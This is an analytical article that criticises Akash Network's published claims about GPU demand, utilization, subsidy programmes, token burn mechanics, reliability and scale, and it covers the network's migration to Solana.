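# Criticism of Akash Network's claims about demand, reliability and security

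## What is Akash, and what does it claim?

Akash Network is an online marketplace for computing power. Independent operators, known on Akash as providers, rent out their machines, and customers, known as tenants, run software on them. Some of the machines contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, records who rents what from whom. Payments pass through a crypto token called AKT. AKT holders can vote on changes to the network and on spending from its shared treasury, the community pool.

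Overclock Labs created Akash and still does most of the development. *Week in Review With Greg Osuri* (Horn, 2022) introduced Greg Osuri as the company's founder and chief executive, and he remains the network's main public voice. In Akash Network's *Cosmos SDK v0.53 Migration*, a request for money from the community pool, Overclock Labs said it had paid the full cost of development and support since 2016 and asked token holders to take on some of it. Akash moved into AI fairly late, and The Block reported that it added Nvidia GPUs only with an upgrade in 2023.

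Osuri has given political, energy-related and commercial reasons for building the network. Cryptonewz (2024) quoted Osuri promising users "the right to compute" and freedom from censorship. In *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Osuri argued that the big clouds concentrate electricity demand in a few places and that a marketplace could spread it out. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (such as Amazon Web Services), set their own prices, and Osuri is betting that many independent owners competing for the same customers will undercut them.

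### How a rental works

A start-up that wants to run an open AI model for its customers on Akash first writes a short configuration file. The file lists the container to run (a program packaged with everything it needs), the processors, memory and GPUs required, and the highest price the start-up will pay. Sending the file to the blockchain creates an order, and providers with suitable machines bid for the job. In Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* (December 2025), Osuri calls this a reverse auction because providers compete by bidding lower prices.

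When the tenant accepts a bid, that creates a lease, the on-chain agreement under which one provider runs one tenant's workload for a price. The blockchain's software holds the tenant's deposit in escrow and pays the provider from it for as long as the lease lasts. If the deposit runs out, the lease closes and the tenant's software stops. Javed counted this among users' main frustrations in *Akash*, the network's review of 2025, and Akash now emails tenants when their balance runs low. Providers can also end leases, and since an upgrade in October 2025 they can record why, according to Akash Network.

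The blockchain stores only the order, the bids, the lease and the payments. The provider's own servers fetch the container and run it off the chain. A lease is therefore decent evidence that somebody committed money to a machine, but it isn't evidence that the machine did useful work or that its owner left the data alone.

Reading Akash's statistics requires distinguishing orders from leases. Javed reported that users created 3.1 million deployments (the requests that start the process) in 2025, 466% more than the year before. The number still active at the end of the year fell by 69%, and Javed took the two changes together as a sign that AI agents were renting machines for short tasks. But new leases rose by only 2.2%, to 126,025, or about one for every 25 deployments. Even an agent that rents a machine for ten minutes needs a lease, so if Javed were right, leases should have surged too.

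Payment has become more indirect. For a while tenants could pay in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, which kept prices stable but steadily reduced AKT's role. On March 23, 2026, Akash switched to a system called the Burn-Mint Equilibrium (BME). Javed's *Akash Network*, the report on the first quarter of 2026, describes the steps. The tenant's payment buys AKT on the open market. The system destroys ("burns") that AKT and issues ACT, a stable token that nobody can trade. The provider receives the ACT and can convert it into newly created AKT at the current market price. Polkachu's *Prop 318*, a copy of the governance proposal behind the upgrade, describes the same two-way conversion.

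Javed wrote that BME makes every workload "a deflationary event" for AKT, which seems too strong. Ignoring fees, buying $100 of computing at $0.60 per AKT burns about 167 AKT. If the provider cashes out after the price has dropped to $0.50, the system creates 200 AKT, a net increase of about 33. The supply shrinks only if the price rises before the provider cashes out, or for as long as the provider holds the ACT.

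### The claims in dispute

Most of the argument about Akash concerns a handful of statements, nearly all of them from Javed's review of 2025.

- GPU utilization of about 60%. Utilization here means the share of available capacity that tenants have leased. Javed gave 60% as the average for 2025 and called it "industry-leading". Osuri had told the ICML audience that Akash reached "approximately 70%", though that was for resources across mixed hardware and may not describe GPUs in particular. Both numbers could be right without measuring the same thing.
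- More than 1,000 GPUs "deployed across the network". Javed did not specify whether this meant GPUs on offer at one moment or every GPU that had ever joined. The difference is large: indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT*, an analysis on a personal blog, gives a snapshot for June 23, 2026 with 249 GPUs, 119 of them active.
- Savings of 70-85% against SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running AI models. The figure belongs to AkashML, through which Akash runs open models for customers who would rather not handle containers, and which had launched only in late November 2025.
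- Readiness for production, and for private data. Javed called Akash "production-ready" and named healthcare, finance and law as fields whose data could go to AkashML when it could not go to a centralized AI provider.

Javed gave no SageMaker price to support the savings figure. The prices in the review are $2-4 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI services bill) for open models on AkashML and $15 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The saving between those prices is 73-87%, close enough to the headline figure to suggest that it came from them. If so, the figure compares different models from different sellers, and a customer who ran the same open model on both Akash and SageMaker might find a quite different gap.

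Akash promoted its network for private data before it offered hardware protection for that data. The same review described confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a workload from the machine's owner, as a prerequisite for healthcare and finance, and scheduled it for March 2026. Simplify's *Akash Network*, a company profile on a jobs site, reproduces the launch announcement, dated July 28, 2026. Akash conceded in the announcement that tenants had until then relied on a provider's reputation, on audits, and on the assumption that operators had neither the time nor the incentive to look at their workloads.

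### How $5 million grew

Two later accounts have treated Akash's total compute spend as a quarterly figure. In the summary at the top of the first-quarter report, Javed wrote that Akash had crossed $5 million in "all-time compute spend", meaning everything that tenants had ever paid. A few lines later, Javed described this less clearly as "an all-time high of $5 million in compute spend", reached between January and March. Simplify misread it as the total for one quarter, listing $5 million as the compute spend for the first quarter and the highest level ever. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, omitted the number but made the same mistake, reporting that compute spending had reached an all-time high in the first quarter.

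Akash's annual figures fit only the first version. Tenants spent $1,384,554 in 2024 and $3,154,814 in 2025, a total of $4.54 million. With spending from before 2024 and the first few weeks of 2026 included, the running total passes $5 million about when Javed reported it. Spending $5 million in a single quarter would have been more than six times the quarterly average for 2025, and well above the total for that year. The phrase "all-time high" caused much of the confusion because it sounds like a record, but it adds no information about a running total, which reaches a new high with every payment.

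Simplify and Daodu misread a report that gave the correct answer in its first line. But Akash wrote the imprecise sentence that made the mistake easy, and the mistake happened to make Akash look better.

### Who is measuring, and what they stand to gain

Akash's usage figures mostly reach the public through Akash's own blog. Overclock Labs also administers the network's GPU subsidies and has asked the community pool to pay for part of its work. In a 2026 governance proposal, archived on the site Polkachu, it put the labour cost of core engineering over two quarters at $648,552. It requested $485,767, which covered the second half of that cost plus a buffer of almost 50% against a fall in the price of AKT, and promised to return any excess. The pool holds AKT, so it can pay for more when the price rises. The people who publish the usage figures therefore gain from good ones, though this doesn't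 make the figures false.

Token holders have mixed motives, because they lose if the pool wastes money but also if bad publicity pushes down the token's price. A holder who publicly complains about subsidies is arguing against their own short-term interest, which makes the complaint slightly more credible.

Claims from crypto research firms need more caution. Messari, whose analysts cover Akash, sells research to investors and also takes payment from crypto projects for regular reports about them. It is unclear whether Akash has paid for any such research. The Polkachu proposal is for engineering, and the $340,000 grant from token holders that Javed mentioned went to a conference in Brooklyn. Neither shows a payment to Messari or any other research firm, and neither rules one out. Until this is known, it seems fair to discount Messari's praise somewhat and its criticism less. Javed offered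 Grayscale's "Top 20" label for AKT as institutional recognition, but similar caution applies there because Grayscale sells crypto investment funds.

Two groups of critics have no obvious stake in the token. Nanos, Nishball and Patel rated the marketplace in *Akash Network*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. They tried to rent GPUs, received no bids, and judged Akash "basically not ready for any workloads". This was one customer's experience, but Akash's blog does not provide tests of this kind. The second group is AI governance researchers, who want to know who could gather large amounts of computing power unnoticed. That gives them a reason to take networks like Akash seriously, and perhaps to overrate them.

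### The move to Solana

By late 2026 Akash had begun to leave its own blockchain, which belongs to Cosmos, a family of blockchains built on common software. The chain depends on about 100 validators to confirm transactions, and holders of AKT secure it by staking their tokens, or locking them up as collateral. In October 2025 Osuri announced a plan to give up the chain and, The Block reported, called the much larger blockchain Solana a "strong contender" to replace it. In December Osuri invited other blockchains to apply, with Overclock Labs as the primary evaluator. Akash Network said it was leaving because staking ties up money that the marketplace could use, and because maintaining a whole blockchain for one application takes engineers away from the product.

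Accounts differ on what the token holders then approved. Akash's press release, *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026), describes the decision as bringing the marketplace to Solana. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), an AI-written summary of that release, says everything will move over 24 months, including AkashML and Homenode, a newer programme for people who rent out GPUs at home.

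Daodu described a smaller decision, which covers only the AKT token. Voting on Proposal 346 ended on November 2, 2026, with 97.3% in favour on a turnout of 69.4%. The proposal approves a version of AKT on Solana, exchangeable one for one with the old token, and a one-way portal that stays open for two years. The "24 months" in the headlines probably comes from the portal's two-year limit. Moving the marketplace needs a separate vote, for which Akash has set no date. The plan for that move calls for a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal.

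The new token was due within two to three weeks of the vote if two independent audits were complete. Akash Network's November recap is headed "AKT on Solana", which suggests that the token launched. Orders, bids and leases remain on the Cosmos chain for now. Once the whole marketplace moves, Akash expects it to cost 0.075 SOL a day (about $7 at early November's price) in Solana fees.

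## Is the demand for its GPUs real, or paid for with tokens?

Critics of crypto computing networks often argue that the networks use tokens to make demand look greater than it is. *The Cost of Speculation*, a post by the crypto consulting firm Chainscore Labs, claims that incentives at networks like Akash create a "temporary demand illusion" that collapses when the subsidies end. The post gives no figures on Akash's customers and doesn't distinguish between several kinds of spending. AKT has paid for GPUs before anyone wanted to rent them, for new customers' free credit, and for chatbots that Overclock Labs runs. Unlike a tenant on free credit, who pays nothing, a tenant on a subsidised GPU may still be paying the full market price.

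Akash's totals for leases and spending don't separate these groups, so each group's share of leases is unpublished. The budgets allow rough limits on those shares.

### GPUs rented in advance

The largest subsidy, the Provider Incentive Pilot (PIP), began in response to a shortage. In January 2024 tenants were using 91% of the network's A100s, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, according to Akash Network's *Provider Incentives Pilot (PIP)*, which set out a $5 million plan to attract more GPUs. Overclock Labs signs contracts with data centres, usually for a year, and pays them from the community pool. It offers the GPUs on the marketplace, collects the rent, and returns what is left after expenses to the pool. If a machine sits idle, the data centre still gets paid and the pool bears the loss.

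AKT holders fund the subsidies mostly through dilution. Akash Network's *December 2023* (2023) proposed raising the rate at which the network creates new AKT from 8% to 13% a year, and the community pool's share from 25% to 40%. In March 2025, holders voted to raise that share to 50%, with 94% in favour. Akash Network's *Proposal to increase Community Pool Tax* (2025) had argued that the first two pilots fuelled the network's growth "in large part". Akash therefore agrees with its critics that subsidies mattered on the supply side.

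| Pilot | Approved | GPUs contracted | Committed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP01 | February 2024 | 328 | $5.1 million |
| PIP02 | November 2024 | 808 | $10.3 million |
| PIP03 | 2025 | 32 of 80 planned | $0.35 million |
| PIP3.5 | 2026 | 120 budgeted | $1.7 million |

The PIP02 total comes from adding up the contracts in Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*. The total is more than three times the $3.15 million that tenants spent on the entire network in 2025, but the two figures cover different periods because the contracts started at different times and some ran into 2026. It is fairer to compare the $15.4 million committed in the first two pilots with the $4.54 million that tenants spent on Akash in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if all of that spending had gone to PIP machines, which it can't have, the pool would have recovered less than a third of its money by the end of 2025.

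When it requested PIP03, Akash Network reported that Overclock Labs had returned nearly 500,000 AKT earned by the GPUs. That revenue was worth roughly $540,000 at the price implied by the request, about $1.08 per AKT, or $1.2 million at the October 2024 price of $2.40. Some contracts were still running, so the final figure should be higher, but it would need to be many times higher to cover the cost.

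Akash also advertises a larger refund, which is easy to mistake for revenue. Javed, in *Q4 2025 Report*, wrote that 3,370,484 AKT was returned to the pool in 2025 and described it as unused capital. (Akash Network first published 3,826,854 and later corrected it, but one list in the annual review still gives 3.8 million.) Much of the refund may be leftover safety margin, since the PIP02 request included a 43% buffer against a fall in AKT's price. Javed, in *2025 Year in Review*, took the refunds as a sign that Akash was moving towards a model in which "capital is only deployed for verified performance". That is hard to reconcile with contracts that pay for the GPUs whether or not anyone rents them.

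The falling token also left the programme with less hardware. The AKT granted for PIP03, requested as $2.01 million, sold for only $902,419. That left $637,990 for 32 B200s, a newer Nvidia model, which had been budgeted at $1,050,624. Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5* attributed the decision to drop them to their price and scarcity, but the company would have struggled to pay for them anyway.

### Why Akash didn't pay for every GPU that turned up

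Akash's original plan included a riskier subsidy that would have divided a fixed number of tokens among suppliers of Nvidia GPUs with at least 24 GB of memory, in proportion to what each supplied. Akash listed "value-extraction by arbitrageurs" among the subsidy's drawbacks.

io.net, a competing GPU network, ran into this problem in the spring of 2024, when people registered large numbers of GPUs that did not exist in the hope of collecting its tokens. Akash had not launched its own scheme, and in Overclock Labs' *Akash Network Provider Incentives Pilot 02* (2024) the company proposed holding off until it had a robust way to verify computing power. Verification took a while: Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* lists on-chain provider verification among the work of the second quarter of 2026.

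In Akash's favour, the contracts went to identifiable companies with real machines, and six of them supplied the 300-odd GPUs of the first pilot. But the arrangement was centralised, because Overclock Labs chose the suppliers, and the existence of the GPUs does not guarantee that they had real customers.

### Can an H100 earn back its cost?

Whether a contracted GPU loses money depends on how often tenants rent it and at what price. PIP3.5 budgeted $1.50 an hour for each H100, another Nvidia data-centre model. The pool owes that for every hour of the year, but Overclock Labs reported that tenants used the network's H100s only 59.3% of the time between December 2024 and November 2025. At that level of use, each rented hour must bring in about $2.53 ($1.50 divided by 0.593) for the pool to break even.

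In Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026), also known as Proposal 329, Overclock Labs asked to keep 10% of revenue from ordinary rentals and 30% from capacity that customers reserve in advance.

| Share of hours rented | Break-even price before fees | With the 10% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3% (H100s, 2025 contracts) | $2.53 | $2.81 |
| 72.1% (all PIP3.5 GPUs, May 2026) | $2.08 | $2.31 |
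| 85% (projection for June 2026) | $1.76 | $1.96 |

Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* gave an average H100 price of $2.73 an hour on November 25, 2026. This is an average of providers' bids, and tenants may well choose cheaper ones. If tenants did pay $2.73, an H100 would make a small loss at the old utilization and a comfortable profit at 85%. A reserved H100 earns rent for every hour of its term, so it breaks even at about $2.14 an hour, even with the 30% fee.

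The earlier pilots had much worse terms. Their committed costs work out at roughly $2.90 an hour for an H100 in PIP01 and $1.90 in PIP02. At 59.3% utilization, the PIP02 machines needed to rent for more than $3.10 an hour to break even, well above even the late-2026 price. The early pilots therefore almost certainly lost money, while the much smaller current one has a fair chance of paying for itself.

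### Free credit for new customers

Until 2025, Akash gave new users $10 to try the network. Overclock Labs' *Akash Tenant Incentives Pilot* (2025) raised this to $100 for up to 600 people a month and added coupons of $250 to $1,000 for promising customers. The first quarter's budget was $315,000 in credit, plus a buffer for changes in AKT's price. AKT holders approved it in August 2025 with 90% of the vote.

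A community member who supported the idea pointed out in the discussion thread, Akash Network's *Akash Tenant Incentive Pilot 01* (2025), that trial users often received no bids because Akash showed their orders to only six providers. Paying users got bids immediately. The commenter wanted Akash to fix this before handing out larger credits, which might also attract abuse. Akash did open the trials to all providers and began asking for a credit card.

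Free credit could have been a large part of the business. The $315,000 budget equals about two-thirds of the network's lease revenue in the last quarter of 2025, though Overclock Labs may have spent much less. Overclock Labs' *AEP Support Services* (2026) budgets a smaller amount, $150,682, for trial credits and other operating costs over two quarters, or 21% of lease revenue in that period. Because that figure includes other costs, trials made up less than 21% unless money left over from the pilot was also in use.

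A trial is worth its cost only if people keep using the service and pay for it. Overclock Labs' *AEP Support Services Q4 2025 / Q1 2026 Funding Proposal Part I* mentions "trial-to-paid conversion" as something the company works on, but gives no rate. That rate would give token holders a better measure of demand than the count of new users does.

### Overclock Labs as a tenant

Overclock Labs is also a customer of the network it built. It runs Akash Chat, a free chatbot, along with a programming interface and an image generator. Its *Community Support for Akash Chat, Akash ChatAPI, and AkashGen* (2025) asked the pool to cover $347,345 of computing for the first half of 2025. If the company bought that computing through Akash leases, as seems likely, six months of these tools' use accounted for 11% of everything tenants spent that year. The company projected the same cost for the second half,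 which would bring the share to 22%.

Some of this money probably returned to the pool that spent it. Overclock Labs credited the first pilot's GPUs with making large open models available on Akash Chat. Where Akash Chat ran on those GPUs, the pool paid a data centre for them, reimbursed Overclock Labs for renting them, and later got the rent back minus expenses. These leases still count towards both spending and utilization. The tools' API had received more than 10 million requests by the end of June 2025, but because the tools were free, that use doesn't show what anyone would pay.

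AkashML is a better sign of outside demand because it sells to customers. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) said AkashML was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to competing AI providers. Index.vn reported almost 120 billion tokens for April.

Revenue is harder to estimate from those numbers. At $2 per million tokens, the lowest price Akash had quoted for AkashML, 1.7 billion tokens a day would bring in $3,400 a day. The whole network's lease revenue averaged about $2,800 a day that quarter. AkashML was probably charging much less than $2, and whether it covered its rent can't be determined from a token count.

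### Three million deployments

The 466% rise in deployments is the weakest evidence of growth that Akash has offered, because the share of deployments that became leases fell from about 22% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. At the 2024 rate, about 570,000 deployments would have produced all of the 2025 leases, so more than 2.5 million deployments remain unexplained.

AI agents are an unlikely source, since even their short jobs need leases. Elsewhere in the 2025 review, Javed mentions a "malicious spam attack" in March 2025, which the network countered by adjusting transaction costs. Spam fits the pattern better, because an attacker can create orders without accepting a bid. But Javed did not describe what the attackers sent or how much, so this is a guess. Monthly figures could test this, since a spike in March would point to spam and a steady climb to something else.

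Spending is a better measure, and it rose 128% in 2025. Some of that came from the company's own tools and free credit, but the known budgets for these are too small to account for all of it.

### The slump and recovery of 2026

Lease revenue fell 45% the next quarter, from $460,510 to $253,250, even though new leases rose 27%. These figures come from a report by Eric Manoukian of Messari, summarised in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Revenue per new lease dropped from about $13 to $6. Either smaller jobs or free trials, which Akash closes after 24 hours, would explain that drop.

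Average GPU use fell 57% to 84 units, and available capacity fell by almost the same proportion to 334. Dividing 84 by 334 gives a utilization of 25%, but the summary lists 33.7%. Averaging the daily percentages could give a different result from dividing the quarterly averages, but the gap is large and TokenPost does not explain it.

Both figures are far below the 60% that Akash claimed for 2025. Based on the same unit counts, the percentage declines imply that utilization was also about 25% in the last quarter of that year. The most likely explanation is that Akash was describing its high-end GPUs. Overclock Labs' averages for the four models in PIP02 ranged from 56% to 62%, close to the claimed figure. If so, "60% GPU utilization" was misleading, because it was true only of the machines Akash had chosen to subsidise.

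The fall in capacity also looks like a test of what happens when subsidies end. Overclock Labs had warned in its PIP3.5 request that GPUs would leave the network as the older contracts expired, and more than half the capacity then disappeared in one quarter. If many tenants had been competing for GPUs, the remaining machines should have filled up, but by Messari's counts they didn't. This suggests that demand was weak but doesn't prove it, since a tenant who needs an H100 can't just switch to a gaming card.

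Akash Network reported that average daily revenue then recovered from $2,297 in February to $4,950 in May, and that utilization of GPUs in the PIP3.5 programme rose from 59% to 72%. Overclock Labs credited its own sales work in a "supply-constrained market". Higher utilization explains only a 22% increase in revenue, so most of the gain must have come from higher prices, additional GPUs or machines outside the programme.

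Starting the comparison in February also makes the growth look larger. Lease revenue had averaged about $5,000 a day in the last quarter of 2025, so by May the network had roughly regained what it lost over the winter. It was still below the 2025 average of $8,600 a day. Even so, usage was rising. Daily spending reached $7,130 on May 28, and the June 23 snapshot showed 119 GPUs in use, up from Messari's first-quarter average of 84.

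There is less evidence for the following months. It is unclear whether token holders approved Proposal 329. If they approved it before July, Overclock Labs had to give them a report on the third quarter by October 30, 2026, with gross revenue, fees, utilization and the amount returned to the pool. The proposal also names the wallet that handles the money, so outsiders could check the transfers. Revenue from reservations would be the most useful figure, because a customer who commits to months of computing is unlikely to be a trial user.

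### What burning tokens can and can't do

The Burn-Mint Equilibrium (BME) changes how a payment moves through the network, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to rent a GPU. If a tenant buys $100 of computing when AKT trades at $0.50, the payment burns 200 AKT. The provider's payout then mints about 167 AKT if the price has risen to $0.60, or 250 AKT if it has fallen to $0.40, though the tenant's purchase is the same $100 in both cases.

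In its funding request, archived on Polkachu, Overclock Labs promises a net burn only if AKT's price rises between payment and payout. The price can also rise without an increase in customer spending. AKT gained 41.6% in the first quarter of 2026 while lease revenue fell by almost half. In *Akash Runs Real AI Compute. AKT Can't Prove It Captures the Value*, Ali (2026) similarly distinguished the network's use from the token's worth.

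Tenants' payments also buy much less AKT than the network sells to support itself. If BME had run for the whole first quarter, those payments would have bought about $253,000 of AKT. Overclock Labs planned to sell AKT to raise the $1.4 million requested from the pool in PIP3.5 and the first support request of 2026. Some of that AKT was a buffer that may have been returned unsold, and the sales could have been spread over several months. Even so, tenants would have to spend several times as much before their purchases exceeded the network's sales.

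## Can serious AI work rely on it, and how small is it beside the large clouds?

Tenants who pay full price still need machines that keep running. The harm from an interruption depends on the job. An inference service uses a finished model to answer requests, so its users see errors until another machine takes over. A training run adjusts a model over days or weeks. Nobody is waiting for an answer, but a failure erases the progress made since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

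On Akash, a checkpoint can be lost along with the machine that stores it. According to slides from the SoCal Linux Expo (2026), an open-source software conference, a container loses the contents of its default storage when it restarts. Some providers offer persistent storage that survives a restart, but tenants lose that data if they move to another provider. Anyone who trains a model for more than a few hours should keep copies outside Akash.

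### How a lease can fail

The most avoidable failure is an empty escrow, which stops the containers and forces the tenant to create a new deployment. Murty wrote in *Automatic Escrow Top-Up*, a post on Akash's blog, that early users' apps went offline "often without warning". Tenants who pay by credit card can now have Akash refill the balance automatically, which largely solves the problem for those who switch it on. Low-balance emails help other tenants only if somebody reads them in time.

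A provider can also take the machine back. Until June 2026, the blockchain gave providers no way to warn tenants first. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* describes the remedy, a notice period of one hour to 30 days. If a tenant asks for one, only providers who accept it can bid. The tenant keeps paying during the notice period, and the blockchain blocks the provider from closing the lease early. A day's notice is plenty for an inference service to start a copy elsewhere, or for a training run to save its work and move. But notice is optional, asking for it may reduce the number of bids, and the blockchain can't stop a provider from unplugging the machine.

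Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* advises tenants whose provider suddenly goes offline to check the chat service Discord, wait 15 to 30 minutes, and then redeploy elsewhere. For services that must stay up, it recommends using several providers, with separate software to divide the traffic between them. This works well for inference. If two providers are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, both will be down together for only about 53 minutes a year. A training run that needs both providers at once would lose about a week a year, because it stops when either one fails.

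Murty (2024) noted in a draft proposal that users "frequently receive no bids" even when a provider has enough free GPUs, because too few of them are in a single machine. For example, a provider with two free GPUs in each of four machines can't serve a container that needs eight. This could explain why SemiAnalysis received no bids. Without a bid, an inference service may be unable to grow with its traffic, and an interrupted training run may be unable to resume.

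The last risk comes from the subsidies. In PIP3.5, Overclock Labs budgeted for one-year contracts on 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s, and these will expire as the earlier ones did. A tenant on one of these machines could then have to look for a replacement at the same time as many others. Whether the machine stays available may depend on a vote by AKT holders, which is an unusual thing for a cloud customer to have to follow.

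### Promises and measurements

Akash has published several uptime figures. Small differences between the percentages mean large differences in lost time.

| Uptime | Downtime allowed per year | What the figure applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 days | Akash's guideline for "growing" providers |
| 99% | 3.7 days | Akash's guideline for "established" providers |
| 99.741% | 23 hours | Requirement for community providers in PIP02 |
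| 99.9% | 9 hours | Example of a guarantee that a provider might advertise |

None of these is a measurement. The 99.741% requirement is the most specific, but Overclock Labs set it only for the community members who were to receive 5-10% of PIP02's budget. Those members also had to run their machines in a data centre with some backup power and cooling, and respond to problems at any hour. These conditions are sensible, but a provider could accept them all and still prove unreliable.

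Customers who reserve GPUs in advance may get a firmer promise. Akash Network's Proposal 329 allots 10% of reservation revenue to "counterparty risk compensation (SLAs)". An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a contract that promises a certain quality of service and usually some compensation if the seller falls short. If the whole 10% went on refunds, it would cover about 36 days of downtime a year, but a refund of the rent doesn't replace a lost training run or customer. The proposal gives no uptime target or refund terms, and its fee for ordinary rentals includes nothing for guarantees.

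Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes closure by a provider as "rare". Blockchain records could help test this, because providers can now give a reason when they end a lease. Akash's *Lease Management* lists instability, planned decommissioning and "unspecified" among the reasons they can choose. TokenPost dates the feature to an upgrade in March 2026, later than the October 2025 date Akash gave, so there may be less than a year of records.

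Even a careful count of those reasons would miss many failures. A provider that has lost power may never record anything, and when the tenant gives up and closes the lease, the blockchain shows a closure by the tenant. A better test would be to rent machines from many providers, check them every minute for several months, and publish how often they failed and how long recovery took. Without such results, Akash's uptime figures show only what it expects of its providers.

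### Akash's evidence that it works

Akash can fairly reply that serious customers already use it. By October 2024, Overclock Labs listed Venice.ai, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and the University of Texas at Austin as tenants. Professional data-centre companies supplied the GPUs for the first pilot. Venice still had ties to Akash in February 2026, when they hosted a hackathon together. But a customer list is weak evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show how much of a customer's work ran on Akash or what happened when a machine failed.

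AkashML's traffic on OpenRouter is stronger evidence. It grew from the 1.7 billion tokens a day that Javed reported to a one-day record of 6.58 billion by about the start of May, according to Index.vn. That record averages about 76,000 tokens a second. Developers on OpenRouter can easily switch to a competitor, so a service that failed constantly would probably not have grown like this.

The traffic doesn't prove that an ordinary tenant would have the same experience. Overclock Labs' engineers support AkashML, and they can choose good providers and keep spare copies running. OpenRouter can also send a request to another company when one fails, so an outage affects users less. The traffic suggests that a skilled team can run a large inference service on Akash, but a small start-up would have to build some of the same protections itself.

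One hackathon team built AkashGuard, which checks a tenant's services every 30 seconds, uses an AI model to diagnose failures, and moves a broken service to a new provider without human help. The project took third place at the hackathon with Venice. Automatic recovery would be especially useful on Akash because the tenant has to reopen the bidding when a provider closes a lease. Without such software, an overnight failure can last until someone is awake to fix it.

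### Buying capacity in advance

Akash's most ambitious answer to uncertain supply is Akash Forwards, a market for GPU time in future months. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity* that certified participants should get access in the first quarter of 2027 and the public in the second. Each contract will fix a type of GPU, a region, a month and a price. Buyers will be able to resell contracts they no longer need.

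During the month of delivery, validators will check each lease once an hour. If a provider stops serving, the system will look for a replacement on the ordinary market. This could be an improvement for an inference service, although a failure can still go unnoticed for most of an hour. A training run would still need its checkpoints stored elsewhere, since a replacement machine won't contain them.

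The replacement promise also depends on spare machines. Akash plans to offer systems with eight B300s, one of Nvidia's newer GPUs, and a buyer whose system fails will need another with the same GPUs, probably in the same region. A large cloud can keep a few idle as spares. On a network with a few hundred GPUs of many kinds, there may be none available, and buyers will most want the guarantee during shortages. The pilot should show how often the system finds a replacement, if Akash publishes the failures as well as the trades.

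### GPUs in people's homes

Homenode would add a very different kind of supply, gaming cards in people's homes. In *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* (2026), Akash Network invited owners of RTX 4090 and 5090 cards to rent them out. Akash was still testing the system when Javed described it in the first-quarter report.

Javed argued that homes make the network more resilient. If an attack destroys a data centre in the Middle East, machines in Seoul and Frankfurt keep running. The network survives, but a tenant whose only copy was in the destroyed building is still offline. The tenant benefits only by running copies in several places, which is also possible with ordinary data centres. A single home is likely to be less reliable than a data centre because it rarely has backup power or a second internet connection, and its owner may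 want to use the computer for gaming.

Home GPUs suit small models best. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and a 5090 has 32 GB, while a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) needs about 35 GB even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two other start-ups that aim to run smaller open models on home machines, and calls the idea's profitability unproven. One of them, Far Labs, plans to split models across several machines, but then one owner switching off a machine can interrupt the whole group.

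There is a large supply of such machines. Salad, an established competitor, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, about 180 times Akash's entire average capacity in early 2026. Demand is less certain. About a month before Homenode opened, Overclock Labs said in PIP3.5 that it had limited its purchase of 5090 capacity to one eight-GPU machine because few tenants wanted 5090s. Homenode may find customers at lower prices, or through AkashML, but Akash had little sign of a 5090 shortage when Homenode launched. What a stranger at home could do with a tenant's data is a separate question, which also applies to hardware in professional data centres.

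### Half a megawatt

Electrical power is a convenient way to compare networks with different GPUs. If each GPU needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, Akash's average capacity of 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 comes to just under half a megawatt. This estimate is probably too high, because many of Akash's GPUs are smaller than the data-centre models for which 1.4 kilowatts is reasonable.

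| | GPUs | Power | Compared with Akash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, average for early 2026 | 334 | 0.47 MW | 1 |
| A mid-tier AI company, 2024 estimate | 5,400 | 7.6 MW | 16 times |
| Akash's proposed GB200 purchase | 7,200 | 10 MW | 22 times |
| CoreWeave, mid-2026 | Not counted | 1,500 MW | 3,200 times |

Futurum Research's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out GPUs, added nearly 500 megawatts in that quarter. At that rate, about every two hours it added as much power as Akash's whole GPU network uses. The hyperscalers, which don't include CoreWeave, run far larger businesses across many kinds of computing.

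The choice of date makes little difference to the comparison. The percentage fall that TokenPost reported implies that Akash had about 790 GPUs in late 2025, before many of the subsidised machines left. An undated counter in Akash Network's *Monetize Your Compute Infrastructure* shows 452, and the June snapshot showed 249. Even 790 GPUs come to only about 1.1 megawatts, less than a thousandth of CoreWeave's total.

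Akash has had plans to grow beyond this range. The largest, Starcluster, proposed buying 7,200 GB200s, Nvidia chips built for large AI clusters. It is unclear whether Akash has bought any. PIP3.5, which moved the B200 money to older GPUs, doesn't mention Starcluster. Overclock Labs called the B200s "a clear target for future expansion" and said the change was a matter of timing, but Akash is still far from being able to buy 7,200 GPUs if it has to postpone buying 32. Even if Akash bought all 7,200, they would equal less than 1% of CoreWeave's power in mid-2026.

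### Why scattered GPUs don't add up

Half a megawatt in one building would be more useful for training than half a megawatt spread among 58 providers, the average number on Akash in early 2026. To train a large model, groups of GPUs usually work on different examples, and each group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next step, and may repeat this exchange hundreds of thousands of times.

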